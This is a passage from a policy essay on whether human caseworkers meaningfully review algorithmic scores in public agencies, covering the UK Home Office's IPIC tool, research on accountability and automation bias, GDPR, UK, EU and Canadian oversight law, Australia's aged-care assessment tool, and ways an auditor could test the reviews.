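which means when p is above 65%. If only acceptance needs a reason, the threshold falls to 35%. With no reasons or reasons for both, it is 50%. A caseworker who is 60% sure that a jobseeker's C is wrong would therefore let it stand under the first rule and change it under any of the others.

This doesn't mean the best rule is to require reasons only for acceptances. Under that rule, a caseworker who is only 40% sure that a score is wrong would reject it to avoid writing an explanation, and would usually replace a correct score with a wrong one. Requiring reasons for rejections can also help developers find the parts of the software that keep producing bad results, and may discourage arbitrary overrides of the kind that widened Kentucky's racial gap. However, an agency that collects reasons only for rejections learns very little about the wrong scores that caseworkers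 accepted.

The effort of giving reasons also depends on who reads them. Kentucky and Poland both required reasons only for disagreeing with a recommendation, but Kentucky's judges overrode recommendations far more often than Polish caseworkers did. Judges have much more independence than job-centre staff, so the rules on giving reasons can't fully explain the difference. Still, having to say two words that nobody checks is a smaller obstacle to disagreeing than having to write a record that a supervisor may later question.

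### A tool that recommends the next enforcement action

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool helps immigration enforcement staff decide which case to work on and what to do next. According to Eastern Eye (2024), it has been in use since 2019–2020 and suggests actions for adults and children.

The Home Office described its IPIC tool to Britain's information regulator, the ICO, during a dispute over a freedom of information request. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) reports that each of IPIC's "business rules" includes or excludes cases that meet certain conditions. The software applies the rule to the widest possible pool of records, managers can narrow the results, and caseworkers get a prioritised list. They can accept a recommendation, which means that the action is appropriate, or reject it. The Home Office said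 that IPIC is not trained, so its rules were written by staff, unlike the statistical weights in the Austrian model.

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The group argues that officials facing demanding targets and a backlog of cases may approve recommendations because this is much less work than examining and rejecting them.

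Privacy International's claim about explanations rests on its reading of training materials that the Home Office released with redactions. The group opposes the tool, but the claim is specific and easy to check, and the group has published the evidence. Its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* includes nine IPIC manuals and training documents, with separate reference manuals for caseworkers and managers.

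The Home Office cited the same kind of material in its defence, telling the regulator that its user guides encourage staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate and that there are no targets for how many they accept or reject. But an agency can sincerely encourage its staff to disagree and still give them a form that makes disagreement slower, and the absence of an acceptance target doesn't rule out pressure to get through cases.

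The Home Office made a better point when it said that accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because staff must still add it to the main casework systems. Acceptance may therefore involve more work than a single click, and a comparison of the two options should include that work. But entering an action in another system does not require the caseworker to explain why it is justified, and they can copy the details across without looking for anything that contradicts them. The step works as a second check only if the caseworker reads the record while it is open.

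According to Privacy International, thousands of people have been listed with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Such errors could lead IPIC to recommend action against the wrong person, and a caseworker who compared the recommendation with the documents might well catch them. That caseworker would then have to explain rejecting the recommendation, whereas a colleague who missed the error would not have to explain accepting it.

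The manuals also give officials longer to change a rejection than to change an acceptance. Privacy International sees this as another push toward accepting. It could also have the opposite effect, since a caseworker may be more willing to reject a recommendation if the rejection is easy to undo. But if a wrongful acceptance can lead to enforcement action, people affected by the tool would benefit more from a longer period for correcting acceptances.

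### Choosing the case or judging the action

The two sides also disagree about how much depends on a recommendation. The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC is not used for applications to enter or remain in Britain, or for decisions on removal directions, immigration bail or bail conditions. It said the tool only recommends which case a caseworker should take up to move it toward a conclusion. Privacy International replies that the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to European citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit.

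The ICO had seen the unredacted material and sided with the Home Office, rejecting the argument that the training guide showed a broader use. Its view deserves weight, although the case was about whether the Home Office could withhold information, not how caseworkers behave. The Home Office's own definition also covers more than the order in which cases are handled. If accepting means that an action is appropriate, the caseworker has judged the action as well as which file to open next.

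If IPIC only put files in order, accepting a recommendation would be a minor administrative step, and writing reasons for it would waste time. If accepting it helps decide what happens to the person, the agency has much more cause to ask for an explanation. The Home Office says that a person reviews every recommendation where its decision would affect an irregular migrant, but this is reassuring only if the reviewer does more than accept the recommendation.

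Published figures do not show how often that happens. Eastern Eye reports that about 41,000 asylum seekers are subject to removal action, but this figure counts people and does not show how many recommendations caseworkers accepted. The regulator's notice contains no acceptance rate either. The Home Office checks IPIC once a year by taking a random sample of data from a feature or business rule. This may reveal a faulty rule, but it would not necessarily show whether caseworkers examined the cases before accepting IPIC's recommendations. A more useful figure would be the share of accepted recommendations that staff later declined to enter in the main system, since this would show whether the second step ever stops a recommendation.

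Privacy International complained to the regulator on 18 August 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* challenges the large-scale processing of migrants' data by IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. Computer Weekly reports that the 94-page submission accuses the Home Office of using "design nudges" that encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The group's case page records no ruling. The Home Office's 2024 statements to the regulator predate the complaint, so they explain the department's general position but don't answer the submission in detail.

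### Answering for the method or for the result

Experiments on accountability support asking people to explain themselves, but the details matter. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an unreliable monitoring aid. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. They missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

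The result did not fully carry over to professionals. In a 1998 study of airline pilots, *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. An agency may find it easier to demand an explanation than to make reviewers feel accountable.

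Researchers distinguish between process accountability, which means justifying how one reached a decision, and outcome accountability, which means answering for how it turned out. The distinction matters when caseworkers can override a score, because outcomes depend partly on luck. A caseworker who answers for outcomes has reason to fear an override that goes wrong, even if it was sensible at the time, while one who answers for the process can defend it by showing what was in the file. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* and found that process accountability led to better judgement.

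Process accountability does not help with every kind of decision. Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga found in 2011 that it improved judgements when people could add up separate pieces of information, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on another. This is a problem for public agencies, because software is already good at adding up separate facts, and caseworkers are most useful when facts interact. For example, a long period out of work means something different if the jobseeker was caring for a parent.

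In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more critically when they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants tend to supply it, and those who learn about the requirement only after deciding tend to defend what they have done. Polish caseworkers could guess what the ministry wanted because it warned them only about changes. Staff can make a similar guess when a form requires reasons only for rejecting a recommendation.

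In a more recent experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Some had to correct the errors they flagged, while others only had to flag them. Having to make corrections made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Writing a reason is a different task from correcting an error, but a person can avoid either by agreeing.

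None of these experiments involved public officials who had to explain decisions about people's benefits, visas or liberty. The Polish figures and the Dutch legal adviser's suspicion about paperwork come closer to that setting, but neither isolates the effect of giving reasons. A trial would be fairly simple. An agency could randomly assign offices to each of the four rules, keep the time per case the same, and then check a sample of files for mistakes.

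### Reasons that fit every file

The most serious objection to asking for reasons is that hurried people will soon stop writing them properly. Croydon's visa caseworkers were already pasting in stock notes, and requiring reasons for every decision would create many more opportunities for this. Writing a reason might take ten seconds instead of the three minutes in the earlier example. The agency would regain its reading time but lose any benefit from the writing, and its records would still show a reason for every decision.

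Drop-down menus make reasons easy to count, which helps developers, but they have the same weakness, because a caseworker can choose "circumstances considered" without having considered any. Free text is harder to count and only slightly harder to fake. Software can now write plausible reasons, so even a detailed explanation is no longer good evidence that the caseworker read the file.

One possible remedy is to require the caseworker to name a fact from the file that the score did not use, and to state whether it supports the result. For the jobseeker in group C, an adviser might write that she is halfway through a bookkeeping certificate, which counts against placing her in that group. An adviser who agreed with the placement would also have to name such a fact. A stock phrase would not satisfy the rule, and a colleague could check the answer against the file in a minute or two.

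The idea depends on caseworkers knowing what the score used, which Allegheny County's hotline tool, for example, did not show. With IPIC, caseworkers may have few relevant facts left to add, because it already draws on a very wide range of data, including health, vulnerabilities, time in detention and location data from electronic tags. In that case, it might be better to ask them which fact in the record would count most strongly against the recommended action.

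Caseworkers could still game either version by naming something true but trivial. The rule could also bring in facts that the designers had left out for good reason, such as a person's religion. Some files contain nothing new, so the form would need to accept "none found", which would quickly become a stock phrase unless someone checked it. The idea is promising, but no published experiment appears to have tested it with public officials.

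The agency could also require fewer written reasons and read them more carefully. It could tell caseworkers in advance that they must explain their decision in a random tenth of cases, selected by the software, whether they accept or reject the recommendation. In the example of 42 cases a day, this would take about 13 minutes, almost the same as requiring reasons for four rejections. Agreeing and disagreeing would take equal effort on average, and caseworkers would have an incentive to examine every file because any of them might be selected.

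Random selection would also make it possible for someone to read the explanations. A manager with 20 caseworkers would receive about 84 a day instead of 840. At two minutes each, checking them against the files would take just under three hours instead of 28. That is still a lot for a manager. Croydon's managers were already too busy for random checks in 2017 and could not have taken this on without more staff.

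## Legal tests of meaningful review, and ways to check whether it happens

A decision is normally outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a caseworker really considered the case, but it may well fall under the article if the caseworker only signed it. Managers and courts may struggle to tell which happened, because a pasted reason can look like a considered one.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the restriction on fully automated decisions to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated means. An EU directive extended the restriction beyond the courts in 1995, and the GDPR later adopted it.

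### When a signature counts

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't specify how much a human reviewer has to do. In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities issued joint guidelines that require meaningful human involvement rather than a token check. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time, but a caseworker needs long enough to read that data.

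If nobody does this, the agency can go ahead only if a contract makes the automated decision necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. People who need a benefit or a visa are hardly free to refuse consent, so most public bodies would need a law. The Austrian employment service faced this problem.

Regulators have had the most success in cases where there was no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million because its software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Nobody had reviewed the suspensions, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), and Uber has appealed. The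 case would have been much harder if an employee had spent 20 seconds approving each suspension.

The same authority has tried to describe the harder cases in guidance. The draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on case law, research and its staff's experience. The final version followed in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, it has four parts, on people, technology, process and governance, and reviewers are expected to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. The guidance treats a token review as something an organisation can cause, whereas the Austrian court in 2020 treated it as misconduct by individual caseworkers.

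Reviewers can catch some errors without understanding the algorithm, as Pittsburgh's call screeners did with a score whose inputs they could not see. But an opaque model does stop a caseworker from judging whether it gave a known fact the right weight. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some organisations went further, telling the authority that meaningful review becomes impossible when nobody can understand the algorithm's data and processes. The Pittsburgh case suggests that this is too pessimistic.

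### Britain puts the test into statute

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was based on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement count, and could use them to exclude reviews below a certain length.

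The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that a person's involvement must be "active and not just a token gesture". It published draft guidance on the new law in March 2026. A summary by the lawyer Amanda Leiu (*Automated decision-making*, 2026) lists what the draft expects of a review, including its timing, the reviewer's power and training, and access to relevant data. A review can come at the right stage and still last only 90 seconds, because timing is different from duration.

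The Act also changed the consequences of failing the test. British organisations may now make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, including telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. An agency that doesn't use sensitive data therefore has less reason to pretend that a hurried caseworker made the decision, but many assessments of jobseekers, asylum seekers and families involve health information.

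The American privacy group EPIC objects that the rules still let an organisation have a person press a button while the software makes every meaningful choice. On paper the Act closes this loophole, since pressing a button is not meaningful involvement. But EPIC's concern is reasonable in practice, because the person affected sees only a letter with an official's name on it, and the agency holds the evidence that the official merely pressed a button. The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

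### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision, so its oversight duties apply even when a caseworker makes the final decision. *Article 14*, in the current text reproduced by the European Commission, requires developers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and asylum.

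Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. The commentary *EU AI Act human oversight* summarises Article 26(2) as a duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Support could include enough time, which is probably the best legal argument in the Act for a caseworker with an impossible daily target. However, an agency could argue that it meets this duty by providing a manual and a helpline.

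Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses too much on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also doubt that a duty to promote awareness would be easy to enforce. Their criticism fits Croydon's visa office well, because even if a developer had warned every caseworker about automation bias, each would still have had 75 green files to decide that day.

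### Canada includes officials who decide with help

Canada's federal rules apply whether or not a decision is solely automated. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they cover systems that make or support a decision at any point, even if an officer decides, so an agency can't avoid them by having an officer sign off. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists rules-based systems and regression among the techniques it covers, so both Poland's points system and Austria's formula would have qualified.

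Before an amendment in June 2025, the directive sorted decisions into four levels by their likely impact. Software could decide alone at the lower two levels. At the upper two, where harm might be hard to reverse, the process needed specific points for human intervention, and the directive said "the final decision must be made by a human". Departments also had to train staff, monitor outcomes and explain refusals. The amendment strengthened testing, monitoring and the responsibility of senior managers, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

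None of these legal texts sets a minimum number of minutes per case, although for the Canadian text this refers to the version before the amendment. A single minimum would make little sense for both tourist visas and asylum claims, and caseworkers could meet it by leaving a file open. A law could instead require each agency to work out how long a proper review takes and set its targets accordingly.

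The AI Act's duties do not yet apply to the scores discussed here because an amendment of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the British guidance as forthcoming.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Has applied since May 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | In force since 5 February 2026, without retroactive effect |
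| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as public benefits and asylum |
| AI Act, for public authorities' older systems | Compliance due by 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |
| Canada's directive | In force, last amended in June 2025 |

### The dispute over human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks such laws can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they assign officials a task people mostly can't do, which is to reliably judge how good an algorithm is and spot its mistakes. Yet an official's presence lets a government defend an algorithm it couldn't defend on its merits, and blame the official when something goes wrong.

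He would instead require the agency to justify and evaluate the system, and a democratic body to review and approve it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this approach "institutional oversight".

The British Home Office defended its visa tool by saying that caseworkers made the decisions, which supports Green's point about legitimacy. His claim about ability is too strong if he means that people can never review algorithms effectively, because caseworkers in Pittsburgh and commissioners in Dane County corrected some of their software's mistakes. Better design can also improve people's performance, as it did for Buçinca's participants when they could not see the AI's advice immediately.

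But when the AI was wrong, even those participants did worse than people who had no AI. So good design can make oversight more useful, but it doesn't make a poor score safe to use. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, similarly complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

Both sides need evidence about how people perform with a particular system, and differ mainly over what should happen while that evidence is missing. Green would keep the system out of use, whereas the Austrian court allowed the employment service to rely on instructions, training and planned monitoring. Green seems right about systems that can lead to someone losing a home or a country of refuge. But the committee that approves software in advance under his remedy can't know that a particular woman is halfway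 through a bookkeeping certificate, so someone still has to ask her.

### Australian assessors who could not change the result

In Australia, an assessor interviews an older person about health, mobility and daily life, but can't act on the answers. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much government-funded care the person gets at home. Under My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), the assessor can enter the answers online, in an app or on paper first. The tool converts them into scores and puts the person in one of eight funding classes.

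Lauren Liao reports in Aged Care Guide that the assessor can't change the class, even when clinical judgement suggests it is wrong. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* notes a small set of predefined exceptions. The assessor therefore has very little authority over the result, however long the interview lasts.

Assessors had not expected this. A government guide of May 2025 allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site. But the government had apparently decided to remove this override before the guide came out. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended, according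 to HelloCare (2026).

The health department says the tool applies published rules, is not AI, and is meant to produce consistent results across the country. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, told parliament that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" (HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors*, 2026). Assessors' answers do determine the class, but this gives an assessor who disagrees with the result a reason to do what some Polish caseworkers did and choose answers that produce the one they want. Letting assessors override the result openly would at least leave a record of the disagreement.

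By June 2026 the government had added a way to escalate disputed results, but critics considered this too modest. That month, Senator Anne Ruston championed a bill to restore the assessors' override, according to HelloCare. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating complaints about the tool.

### How an auditor could test a review

An agency could give its caseworkers training, an override button and written authority, and they could still leave the files unread. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper on the AI Act, describes the trade-off between checklists, which are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, and proper tests, which take time and money. An auditor can choose from at least five measures, illustrated below with an invented office.

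An auditor can use time logs to measure the minutes between opening a file and deciding it, separately for each type of case, and compare them with the time needed to read the file. A complex file of 3,000 words takes 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If caseworkers close most such files in four minutes, they can't have read more than a third of each at that speed. An overall average could hide this. For example, 90 simple cases at eight minutes each and ten complex ones at four minutes each average 7.6 minutes.

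A very short consultation time is good evidence of perfunctory review, unless one obvious fact settles the case or the caseworker already knows the file. A long time is only weak evidence of careful review, because a file can stay open while the caseworker does something else, and staff who know that managers monitor these times can leave files open on purpose.

An office-wide override rate can hide a few caseworkers who never disagree with the software, so the auditor calculates the rate separately for each caseworker. Suppose the office rate is 5% and cases are assigned at random. A caseworker with 200 cases should make about ten overrides, and chance would rarely take the number outside a range of 4 to 16. Someone who overrides the software 5% of the time would have less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of making no overrides in 200 cases. In 40 cases, the chance is 13%, so the auditor should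 not accuse anyone based on so few cases.

The comparison fails if some caseworkers get easier files, and it can't detect an office where everyone is equally careless. Staff who want to look normal can also override a few borderline scores without reading the files.

In a **blind second review**, another caseworker decides a sample of closed cases without seeing the score or the first decision. Suppose the original caseworkers agreed with the score in 196 of 200 cases (98%) and the blind reviewers agreed with it in 150 (75%). Seeing the score may then have moved about 23 in every 100 decisions toward it. Ordinary disagreement between caseworkers should not produce such a gap, because it would affect agreement with the score in both groups.

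The gap measures the score's influence, some of which is desirable when the score is good. Auditors can also create a gap by accident if they give the blind reviewers more time than the original caseworkers had. Keeping the review blind is difficult too, because case notes may mention the score, as Croydon's did, and the auditor would have to remove it first. A second reviewer who works from the file also won't learn about the bookkeeping certificate if the first reviewer never asked.

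To learn about the original review from appeals, an auditor should check whether the winning evidence was already in the file. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 people, 200 appeal and 80 win. Those 80 are 40% of appeals but only 8% of refusals, and nobody knows how many of the 800 who didn't appeal would have won. If the evidence was already in the file in 60 of the 80 cases, caseworkers overlooked or misjudged it in at least 6% of all refusals. If the applicant produced it later, the original review may have been sound.

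Appeals reveal problems slowly, and people rarely appeal against a mistake in their favour. An agency can also improve its appeal figures without improving its decisions, by conceding strong appeals before a hearing or making appeals harder to bring.

An auditor can test whether reviewers notice errors by adding fictitious cases to their ordinary workload, some with a deliberate mistake such as another person's criminal record or a summary that omits a key fact. The detection rate is the share of inserted mistakes that reviewers catch. Pittsburgh's database fault was in effect an accidental version of this test.

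If caseworkers catch 6 of 20 inserted errors, the detection rate is 30%. With so few errors, the true rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate a 95% range, known as the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is 0.3, n is 20 and z is 1.96. The result is about 15% to 52%. So the office may catch one error in seven or about half of them, but it is very unlikely to catch 80%. With 60 errors caught out of 200, the range would narrow to 24–37%. Both ranges assume that the results are independent, which they would not be if two caseworkers handled all the test files.

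The test also needs files without errors, because a caseworker who rejects every score would catch all 20 errors. Real errors may be subtler than invented ones, and caseworkers will try harder if they recognise a test file or hear that it is test week. The auditor must ensure that no test case leads to action against a real person. In a job centre, where much of the relevant information comes from conversation, the test might require actors.

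### Finding out whether time is the problem

Twenty test errors may be enough to show that a review is poor, but not why. In Lijo's model, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, a 30% detection rate corresponds to about 1.8 minutes of looking, and doubling that time should raise the rate to 51%. To test whether lack of time is the reason, an auditor could give a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers twice as long. The auditor would need about 80 test errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

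Caseworkers could also privately record any mistake they notice, whether or not they correct it. Comparing the number of mistakes noticed with the number corrected would help distinguish between the four requirements for real review.

| What is missing | Errors noticed | Errors corrected | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Few | Few | Longer reviews |
| Information | Few, however long the review | Few | Access to the records or the score's inputs |
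| Authority | Many | Few | Power to change the result |
| Incentive | Few or many | Few | Different targets, or less blame for overrides |

A caseworker who will get no credit for finding a mistake may stop looking for one, so their reviews may look like those of a colleague who ran out of time. More time would help the colleague, but the first caseworker might spend it on the next file.
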